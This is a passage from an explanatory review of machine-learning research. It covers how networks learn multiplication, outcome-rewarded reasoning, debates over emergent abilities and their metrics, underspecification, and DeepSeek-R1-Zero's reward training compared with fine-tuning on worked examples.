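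The network first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the hundreds digit. It never learned the remaining four. The highest digit is probably easy because the leading digits of the two numbers largely determine it. The middle digits are harder for much the same reason as parity. Someone who knows three of the four products in a column can't tell the last digit of the column's sum, since the fourth product could change it to almost anything. The network benefits little from including one more product until it has nearly all of them.

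Bai and colleagues checked this by changing one input digit at a time. In the network trained only on answers, some input digits that should have affected the answer's middle digits had almost no influence on them. The loss on the middle digits stopped falling, even though they were by then the only remaining source of error and so produced all the gradient.

In the second kind of training, the examples first included the working, which for 12 × 34 would be 48, then 360, then their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the beginning of the working, until only the question and answer remained. After 13 passes, the network multiplied perfectly without writing any steps. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the results needed to compute each answer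 digit.

A two-layer network can therefore do the whole calculation internally. Suitable weights exist, but gradient descent didn't find them from the answers alone.

The third kind of training involved no written working. Bai and colleagues made part of the network estimate the running sum for each digit and added the squared error to the usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7} (z_k - \hat c_k)^2$$

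Here zₖ is the network's estimate and λ sets how much the extra target counts. In the tens column of 47 × 86, the network would have to produce 84 as well as the digit 4. This time it learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, working inwards until it had learned them all.

The running sum is a much smaller hint than a full solution, since it doesn't show how to find the individual products. But somebody had to know that this one number summarises everything the later digits depend on. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the fix is specific to multiplication, but expect that more general ones exist.

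Their failure rate doesn't apply to all networks either. They mention a two-billion-weight model that another team fine-tuned on multiplication, which levelled off at 95%. Their 12-layer experiment shows only that a moderate increase in size makes no difference.

### Why easy examples matter

The networks discussed so far had to match targets fixed in advance. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can use any steps that lead to it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies when such a reward is enough for a model to find a good procedure.

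In their task, the model gets the links of two separate chains in jumbled order and a starting point on one of them, and it has to name the end of that chain. It can write down as many intermediate points as it likes, and it earns a reward if the first chain end it names is the right one. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always answer in a single step when the chains are long. The obvious procedure is to follow the links one by one, but a model that moved back and forth along the correct chain would eventually earn the same reward, so the reward alone doesn't favour the efficient procedure.

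Ran-Milo and colleagues nevertheless proved that training leads to the efficient one if enough of the examples are easy, meaning that they start within a fixed distance of the end. If c is the share of easy examples and n is the length of a chain, the model takes each step in the right direction with probability at least 1 − ε after a training time of order

$$\frac{n^2}{c\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This also holds when the model starts further from the end of the chain than it ever did in training. If every training example instead requires the model to cover at least a fixed fraction of the chain, its behaviour hardly changes until it has trained for a time exponential in n.

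A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the model moves forward with probability p at each step and otherwise jumps somewhere at random, after which it is equally likely to finish on either chain. If it starts m steps from the end, its chance of a reward is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,p^m$$

Raising p from 0.90 to 0.91 increases this chance by about 0.9 percentage points when m is 2, but by only about 0.003 points when m is 100. On long problems the model earns a reward about half the time however it behaves, so the reward is almost no help in judging whether a single step was good. Rewards on short problems do help, and the same step works at any distance from the end.

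The proof depends on strong assumptions. It covers a one-layer transformer without the usual softmax, and training changes only some of the weights. The training examples must be either very easy or very hard, although experiments suggest this is unnecessary. Most importantly, the model must start with a slight bias towards moving forwards rather than backwards, which Ran-Milo and colleagues regard as a stand-in for pretraining.

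They also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an ordinary pretrained language model with about three billion weights. Each problem was a set of equations that defined variables in terms of one another, and the model had to find the value of one variable. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format. On problems of difficulty 15, the model scored 52.9% after training on that difficulty alone. It scored 96.2% after training on a mixture of difficulties from 1 to 15, and 91.6% when the mixture stopped at 10.

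The mixtures were more varied, and the variety itself might have helped. But easy problems still improved accuracy substantially when the researchers held constant the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training. Training only on very easy problems didn't work either. At 52.9%, the failure seems milder than the one in the theorem, but the training loss had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have helped.

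### From small networks to large pretrained models

A large language model can still calculate a parity or multiply two numbers by writing out the working or running a program. Most of the failures occurred in networks that started from random weights and had to produce the answer directly, whereas a pretrained model has already trained on many worked solutions. Qwen had never trained on the equation problems, but it could already write arithmetic steps and sometimes reach a right answer. Its success is therefore good evidence that outcome rewards can organise steps a model can already produce, but much weaker evidence that a network could find the steps without human text.

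The theorem about parity is also a poor model of most useful tasks, because it assumes that partial knowledge of the rule is worthless. A reader who understands only half the words in a film review can often tell whether the critic liked the film. Barak and colleagues ask how often practical tasks, such as writing programs, contain smaller problems that resemble parity, but nobody has a good estimate.

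Where such problems do occur, waiting for more computing power is a bad strategy. If each additional relevant bit doubles the work, and computing power doubles every 18 months, as Sutton assumes, then ten years of progress lets a network handle only about seven more bits. Adding one intermediate target to the training can help far more than those ten years.

For models that can already write steps, easy examples may be an alternative to worked solutions. A developer who wanted a model to multiply long numbers could include many products of one- and two-digit numbers and reward only correct answers. Someone would still have to know which problems are easy, but that takes much less work than writing a solution to each one.

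## Can abilities that nobody trained for be predicted and relied on?

Large language models learn many skills during pretraining that nobody set as a target, and developers often discover them only by testing the finished model. To plan around such a skill, a developer would need to know when it will appear and how far it extends. Researchers have made some progress on the first problem and much less on the second.

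### The jumps of 2022

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. They collected examples from several model families. Most came from tests in which researchers put a few solved problems in the prompt, without further training, and compared models of different sizes. Wei and colleagues looked for scores that stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise sharply.

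Three-digit addition is a typical emergent ability. OpenAI's GPT-3 got 1% of sums right with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to figures cited in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025). Other examples included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues also counted a technique as emergent if it helped only large models.

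| Ability or technique | Model | Weights when it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion |
| Math word problems with a chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion |
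| Eight-digit addition after fine-tuning on written steps | LaMDA | 40 million |

In the last row, people deliberately supplied the method by training models on written steps. This began to help at less than one four-thousandth the size of the first model to manage four- and five-digit sums without such training.

The word-meaning task supports Sutton's faith in computation. When GPT-3 failed the task, its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective was at fault. Google's PaLM later succeeded with the same general design and about eight times as much training computation. But factors other than size also mattered. On 14 other tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice as large, did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. They also warned that an ability could appear and then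 stop improving before it was good enough to use.

### How a metric can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. If a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is correct is p¹⁰.

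| Chance that each token is right | Average wrong tokens per answer | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

If an answer has ten parts that must all be correct, and errors are independent, a model whose accuracy on each part rises from 0.5 to 0.8 makes three fewer mistakes per answer on average but still gets most answers wrong. With a smaller improvement, from 0.8 to 0.99, it gets most answers right.

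To bring in model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows. For an answer of L tokens, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \left(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right)^{L}, \qquad \alpha<0$$

where c and α are constants for a family of models. Nothing in the formula changes suddenly, but for long answers the curve looks like a jump. Small tests exaggerate the effect. If a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, a test with 100 questions has a 90% chance of recording no correct answers at all.

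The GPT-3 figures for addition fit this account fairly well. If each answer has three digits and the model gets each one right independently, whole-answer accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy therefore rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling in model size between the first two models and about 13 between the second and third. The jump in whole-answer accuracy could have happened without a sudden improvement in the underlying skill.

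Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, improvement was smooth. When they used more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model's top choice is correct. They also created a jump in a simple image network by counting a reconstructed picture as a success only when its error was below a cutoff.

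They did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities, and a smoother metric does not make the original one unimportant, since someone adding up a bill needs every digit to be right. Developers also can't necessarily use a smooth metric to predict when the answers will become usable. Wei and colleagues had already found, on six tasks, that the loss improved in small models whose accuracy was still near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict the scale at which accuracy would rise sharply. Researchers have since had some success in controlled settings, where accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes. But *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction as a challenge, even with carefully chosen metrics.

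### Jumps that remain

Some abilities still appear late when the metric is changed. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on up to three trillion tokens and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of 12 datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, which contained exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed at chance until its pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 11% for the correct next token. After that, scores climbed gradually.

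Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on different amounts of text and found that models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. They therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

They then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The first, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, stayed flat until the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. This score improved before the threshold, but never beyond 0.75, which a model that knows nothing can get by giving each of four options 25%. If it instead puts all its confidence in one option, it averages 1.5, so the score can improve smoothly just because the model becomes less confident. Although all-or-nothing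 metrics can hide progress, a continuous metric can therefore suggest progress where there is none.

The loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so the figure of 2.2 is not a general law. Researchers also found the threshold only after training models past it. Du and colleagues say there may be no further thresholds at larger scales. But the pattern also appears in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), where small models of different sizes began to recall sequences at about the same loss.

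Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. When these models had to add numbers longer than those in their training, they split into a group that did well and a group that did badly. The split remained under a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

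*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result for Pythia, an open family of language models. It used models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten random seeds for each size. Abilities appeared abruptly when a model learned which earlier tokens to use for a task. The timing varied from run to run, and larger models learned this earlier and more often.

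Chance differences between training runs could make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose 20% of small models and 80% of large ones acquire a skill. A laboratory that trains one of each has a 64% chance of finding the skill only in the large model and a 4% chance of finding it only in the small one. The average over many runs would rise smoothly with size, but nobody trains the most expensive models many times. A developer could therefore know the odds of an ability and still not know whether the next model will have it.

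The metric probably explains many published jumps, especially in exact-answer scores, but it can't explain late starts or split results that remain under continuous measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly suggests testing whether any jump claimed in future survives different metrics, subsets of questions and prompts, and looking for a mechanism inside the network that accounts for it.

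### The order in which skills appear

The order in which language models acquire skills may be easier to predict than the timing. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose that models acquire skills in a stable order during pretraining, even though nobody arranged the training text to teach them in that order. They call this an "implicit curriculum".

Liu and colleagues wrote 91 small tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as copying a word, naming a country's capital or turning "run" into "running". The other 38, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING" or translating a word and then spelling the translation backwards, combined simple operations. They gave these tasks to open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. They tested about 20 saved versions of each model from the first trillion tokens of training, and counted a skill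 as acquired when accuracy passed a fixed threshold, such as 80%.

Copying and simple cases of working out what a pronoun refers to came first. Changing between capital and small letters followed, then word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic and many of the combinations came last.

To compare two models, the researchers used a rank correlation, which is 1 if both acquired the skills in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Over 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and never fell below 0.64. It was 0.87 even for two models trained on very different text, one on a lot of code and the other on mostly ordinary language.

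In 54 of 76 cases, the combined skill also appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three, all involving the first letter of a word, it appeared before both. A model that can do a combination before it can do the parts may not be solving it by doing one operation and then the other.

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict how a model would learn a combined task without testing it on that task during training. They recorded the model's internal activity on each task and assumed that tasks with similar activity would have similar learning curves. The predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model, and were off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points. For one 7-billion-weight model, they explained 99% of the variation for translating French into English and capitalizing the result, but only 51% when the translation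 went from English into French. The average error grew by 13.5 points when the researchers made predictions from the simple tasks alone, so knowing how a model learns those tasks is not enough to predict accurately how it will learn the combined one.

This is good evidence that pretraining is more orderly than sudden jumps suggest, and it could help developers check whether a training run is on schedule. But the method fills in a missing curve for a completed run, using that model's results on other tasks. It does not forecast what a larger model will be able to do. The common order also became much weaker when the researchers measured each model against its own best score instead of a fixed threshold. In addition, the tasks are far simpler than most paid work.

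### Whether the abilities were already in the data

Even if nobody chose an ability as a training target, the training text may have contained examples of it. Web pages and books are full of sums, translations and exam questions with answers. The choice of training data can affect whether a model gains an ability. According to Wei and colleagues, for example, models could answer questions in Persian only if they were trained on PaLM's data and had at least 62 billion weights.

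*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes about 1,000 experiments by Lu and colleagues. Models that had only been pretrained couldn't solve the benchmark tasks unless the prompt contained examples. Models that had also been fine-tuned to follow instructions could solve tasks without examples, but these were largely the same tasks that models could solve with examples. Lu and colleagues conclude that the supposedly emergent abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the use of information in the prompt to work out what to do. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) likewise attributes the advantage of larger models to a better ability to draw on their pretraining data.

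But the data can't account for everything. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and a model that adds 80% of them correctly has probably not seen most of those sums. It must have generalized from examples that people wrote down for other reasons. Many "emergent" abilities therefore depend on human knowledge that entered the model without anyone listing it. These abilities support the case for supplying knowledge as data at least as much as the case for supplying only a goal.

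This account also gives a rough way to predict failures. Skills that people rarely show in writing should appear late or not at all, which fits Rogers's argument about rare cases. In Liu and colleagues' tests, accuracy on combinations that included spelling a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training. Text contains few reversed words, though the way models split words into tokens may also have contributed.

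### What counts as emergence

Krakauer and colleagues think researchers use the word "emergence" too freely. In physics, it usually means that a few large-scale quantities can describe and predict a system without the details of its parts. An engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from quantities such as pressure, without tracking each molecule. Before calling a network's ability emergent, they want evidence of an equally compact description of what happens inside the network that explains its behavior without going through all the weights. A surprising test result is not enough for them. Neither is a sudden improvement, because a computer program may also do nothing useful until someone adds the last line, and nobody would call that emergent.

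Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of emergence. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and nearly identical parts produce complex behavior, as atoms do when they form a crystal. In "knowledge-in" emergence, a system absorbs structure from a complicated environment. Language models show the second kind, since training adjusts each weight to fit an enormous amount of human text. Krakauer and colleagues suggest that this text may in effect have programmed the models' abilities, and that the more of the world that language already describes, the less surprising those abilities are.

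One of the better candidates for emergence is OthelloGPT, a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had shown it a board. But a later study described this apparent representation as a large "bag of heuristics", or a collection of separate rules of thumb.

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capabilities from emergent intelligence. A calculator has impressive capabilities, but it can't adapt one method to a different kind of problem. They reserve "intelligence" for solving many problems quickly with a few reusable ideas, and think language models have at best shown emergent capability. Because this definition concerns how efficiently a system solves problems, a correct answer to a hard problem alone wouldn't refute their view. The evidence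 they ask for about a system's internal workings also matters in practice, because a compact method is more likely to work on new cases than a collection of rules of thumb.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, made a more basic objection in his 2007 essay "The Futility of Emergence". He argued that saying intelligence emerges from neurons feels like an explanation but predicts nothing. He suggested replacing "emergent" with "magical" and checking whether the sentence had become any less informative. He didn't object to saying that something arises from a particular mechanism, as long as the speaker names it. Wei and colleagues' definition passes this test as a description, since measurements could contradict the pattern it describes. It would fail as an explanation, but they admit that they have few compelling explanations.

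Yudkowsky's "Artificial Addition", from the same year, imagines people who can add by instinct but don't know how they do it. Some of their engineers build calculators by entering sums such as "seven plus six equals thirteen" one at a time. Others hope that arithmetic will emerge from a large enough network, or wait for a computer as powerful as a brain. Yudkowsky mocks all of them for trying to avoid the work of understanding addition.

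His criticism of entering facts one at a time has held up well. The other half of his argument has not, because networks have learned to add from examples without anyone giving them a definition of addition. Understanding addition still helped a great deal, since Lee and colleagues needed far fewer examples once they used what they knew about carrying to design the training text.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the concept of emergence. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but he argues that nobody can work out from the neurons what the whole network will be able to do, so people have to train it to find out. He compares networks to the weather, where tiny differences can have large effects, and cites a finding that changing a single starting weight by about one ten-billionth can alter the outcome as much as choosing all the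 starting weights again.

Havlík therefore considers disputes about metrics, loss and prompts irrelevant. If people had only ever built large models, the same abilities would exist but nobody would have seen a jump. He also rejects the idea that in-context learning explains the abilities away, because a prompt is just an input and the network still has to process it. He is right on both points, but by his definition, recognizing cats is emergent even in a network trained on pictures of cats. The concept then covers almost everything a network learns and doesn't help predict which untaught abilities will appear.

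A system that is sensitive to small changes can still be predictable in some ways. We can predict that July in Prague will be warmer than January next year, even though we can't forecast the weather on a particular day. Likewise, Liu and colleagues found that models learned skills in a similar order even when their starting weights and training data differed.

### An ability with no stated range

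If a developer trains a network to add numbers of up to three digits, users know where the training stopped. When an ability that nobody trained for turns up in testing, nobody has described its range, and a good score applies only to questions like those in the test. Answer length alone can make a large difference. In Schaeffer and colleagues' simple model, a network that gets each token right 99% of the time gets 90% of ten-token answers right but only 37% of hundred-token answers. A network that checks its work can do better, but users would have to test whether it does.

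A deeper problem is underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. Developers then can't use the test results to choose between these models.

Their simplest illustration comes from epidemics. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at first, and a share γ of infected people recover each day. While almost everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows as

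$$I(t) \approx I(0)\,e^{(\beta-\gamma)t}$$

Early data therefore determine only the difference between β and γ. For example, β = 0.30 with γ = 0.10 gives the same early growth as β = 0.25 with γ = 0.05. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and about 48% in the second.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pictures, but their accuracy differed much more on distorted ones, such as pixelated images. Networks trained to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina performed about equally well on the usual test, but their performance differed on pictures from a type of camera that was not in their training data.

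Untaught abilities are especially vulnerable to this problem. The seed experiments with language models show that the same procedure can produce one model with an ability and another without it. Developers usually choose between versions using existing tests, which don't cover abilities that nobody has thought of. A new version may therefore be better on average but lose a skill that some users depend on.

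Performance can also vary a lot between tasks that look similar to a person, a pattern often called jaggedness. Econlib, an economics website, describes a January 2026 model of this by the economist Joshua Gans. In the model, an AI system's knowledge covers certain points in a landscape of problems, and the system is less reliable in the gaps between them. Scaling adds points and shrinks the average gap, but the gaps remain uneven, and users run into the large ones more often than the average suggests. Suppose one gap has length 1 and another has length 9. The average length is 5, but a question that falls at random in the two gaps has a 90% chance of landing in the longer one, so the average gap a user meets is 8.2. If scaling halves both gaps, that figure drops to 4.1, but 90% of the questions still land in the longer gap.

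Gans's model is theoretical, but the Center for AI Safety found the same kind of unevenness when it tested models on freelance projects in mid-2026. The models succeeded quickly at programming but failed at transcribing music. Projects that take people longer were no harder for the models, so a user could not have predicted which ones would fail from human working time.

### Taught abilities can fail too

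People who rely on emergent abilities can reply that explicit teaching gives no guarantee either. Marcus trained a network specifically to copy binary numbers, and it still failed on odd ones. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers were also trained for the job they were tested on. Written rules can fail too, as Towell and Shavlik's promoter rules did. An ability can also extend well beyond what anyone taught. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that a network rewarded only for right answers could learn to follow chains longer than any in its training.

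This reply is largely correct. How well an ability generalizes depends more on the method the network has learned than on whether anyone intended the ability. But teaching gives developers a record of what they covered. A developer who taught a model addition up to three digits knows to test four digits first, while one who only notices that a model can add has to discover the range over which it works.

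Users can get some assurance about either kind of ability by testing the model on the work they want done. If it completes 300 randomly chosen cases without an error, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below 1%. They have to repeat the test for each new version of the model, and the result does not cover kinds of cases missing from the sample.

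## Does rewarding right answers create new skills?

Developers can train a pretrained model by rewarding right answers, without showing it the steps to reach them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model trained this way. Its score in a mathematics contest rose fivefold during the training. Researchers still disagree about whether such training creates new skills or makes a model use skills it already had.

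### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked solutions because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer, but gave no advice on how to reason. A program compared answers to math problems with the known results and ran the model's code on test cases. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

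Their main test was the AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students. On the 2024 problems, the model got 15.6% of its attempts right before the reward training and 77.9% right afterwards. Its score rose to 86.7% when the researchers sampled 16 answers to each problem and took the most common one. Both scores after training are much higher than the average human competitor's.

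The model's responses also became longer during training. An extended version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), reports that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. In one response, the model stopped partway through its algebra and started again, which the researchers call an "aha moment".

The researchers probably had some influence on when these habits appeared, even though the habits look spontaneous. The word "wait" became much more common after about 8,000 training steps. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum response length, and they credit this change with a jump in both length and accuracy.

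The model saw no worked solutions during the reward training, but its pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including written-out reasoning, and some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models. At the start of the reward training, it already solved about 55% of the hardest problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition problems. By the end it solved about 90%.

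To test whether the improvement depended on text from other reasoning models, the team repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for a version that its makers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. So a model can improve in this way without being trained on a reasoning model's output, though this one had been trained on plenty of human mathematics.

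Model size also mattered. In early attempts with two smaller models, of 7 and 16 billion weights, the team saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer.

### Learning from the difference between attempts

The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. For R1-Zero the model made 16 attempts at each one. If the attempts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

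$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula gives the following values:

| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
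|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |

A single success among 16 attempts therefore has a large effect. But if every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny number to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model then learns nothing from problems beyond its current ability. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of solving a problem, about 98% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success. R1-Zero's format reward could still vary within such a group, but that would only teach the model how to format its answers.

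Sutton's temporal-difference learning estimates the chance of success after every step, which might offer a way around this. DeepSeek chose not to train a separate network to make such estimates. One reason was that a model may later retract what it has written, so a partial solution is a poor guide to the final result.

### Why the released model began with examples

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore began training DeepSeek-R1, the model it intended for users, with several thousand curated examples of reasoning.

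According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the motive was "primarily product-driven", because users prefer reasoning that sounds like a person thinking aloud. Most of the content came from R1-Zero. The team sampled its solutions, kept the correct, readable ones, and had people and another language model rewrite them in a conversational style. The paper warns that this style reflects DeepSeek's engineering choices and could make users trust the model more than they should.

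DeepSeek then alternated between fine-tuning and reward training. Each round of fine-tuning started again from the original pretrained model:

| Model | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on the curated examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
| The same after reward training | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Pretrained model fine-tuned on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
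| The same after more reward training (R1) | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Guo and his co-authors describe the 59.0% as a partial loss of reasoning ability compared with R1-Zero. But training had started from 15.6%, so a few thousand examples produced about 70% of the gain that R1-Zero made over more than five million attempts. The later set of 800,000 examples, about three quarters of which contained reasoning, was enough to match R1-Zero without further reward training.

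The same was true of smaller models. DeepSeek gave a Qwen model with 32 billion weights more than 10,000 steps of reward training, and it scored 47.0% on the AIME. When the team fine-tuned the original Qwen model on the 800,000 examples instead, it scored 72.6%. Worked solutions are therefore an efficient way to pass on a skill once some model has it. But a model trained with rewards had generated most of these solutions, so the comparison does not show that people could have written equally useful ones.

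### Two models under the same training

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) asked why reward training works much better on some models than on others. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They trained two models the same way, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about three billion weights. Both did badly at first. Qwen began to improve quickly after about 30 training steps and finished at around 60% accuracy, while Llama stalled at around 30%.

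The researchers looked for four habits in the models' responses: checking results, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before training. Its scores improved as it checked and backtracked more often, whereas Llama hardly did either.

They then fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed these habits. After this priming, the same reward training brought Llama up to Qwen's level. Priming with empty reasoning, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left it at 30–35%. So Llama needed examples of how to search, not just room to write more.

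Claude's solutions were not always correct, and the team also made a set with only wrong answers. Llama did just as well after priming with this set. The wrong solutions still demonstrated checking and backtracking, and the reward could later be used to separate successful attempts from failed ones. Gandhi and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already appears in successful attempts.

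The priming examples all came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried continuing Llama's pretraining on more general text, mathematical web pages selected and rewritten to contain more of the four habits. Llama again caught up with Qwen. Both experiments involve one simple game and small models, but they are good evidence that outcome rewards work better when a model has first trained on text that shows these habits, even if the text doesn't contain the right answers.

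### One try or many

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try. To find out what a model can do at all, researchers also use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of its tries has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 tries (a pass@64 of 0.73). If training raises its single-try success rate to 50%, users will notice a large improvement, but the training may only have made an existing skill more reliable.

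Training can even make a model better on one try and worse on many. Suppose a test has two problems:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 2% | 2% | 99% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Cai and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues in which standard reward training often raised models' scores on a single try. When the models were allowed many tries, the original models matched the trained ones and sometimes did better. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

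The measure can credit a model for a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. This favors the original model when researchers allow many tries. Cai and colleagues mention other work that considers the reasoning as well as the answer, and reward training looks better in that work.

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) summarizes two other results from 2025 that count more directly against Yue's conclusion. In the ProRL project, Liu and others reported that after prolonged training, a model could solve some problems that the original model had failed even when sampled many times. Yuan and others trained models on an artificial task and found that they could learn to combine skills they already had into solutions that the original model did not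 find.

Combining skills makes it harder to say what counts as new. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts would very probably all fail. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will succeed on about 36% of attempts. The solution is then new for practical purposes, even though the model could already do each step some of the time.

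### Shortcuts in a rewriting task

Nobody knows everything in an ordinary language model's training text, so it is difficult to trace where a solution came from. Abdulsalam and his co-authors avoided this problem in July 2026 by training a small transformer from random weights in an artificial world of symbols, where a rule might let the model replace "dff" with "b". During pretraining, the model saw long chains of single replacements. During the reward training, it had to reduce a long string to one target symbol, and it earned a reward if the steps had the right format and the last symbol was correct.

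The model could write at most 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one replacement at a time. It had to combine replacements into single steps, which nobody had shown it. For example, if the rules turn "ae" into "c" and "bc" into "a", it can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

Before the reward training, the model solved few of the 80 test problems even with 1,024 tries:

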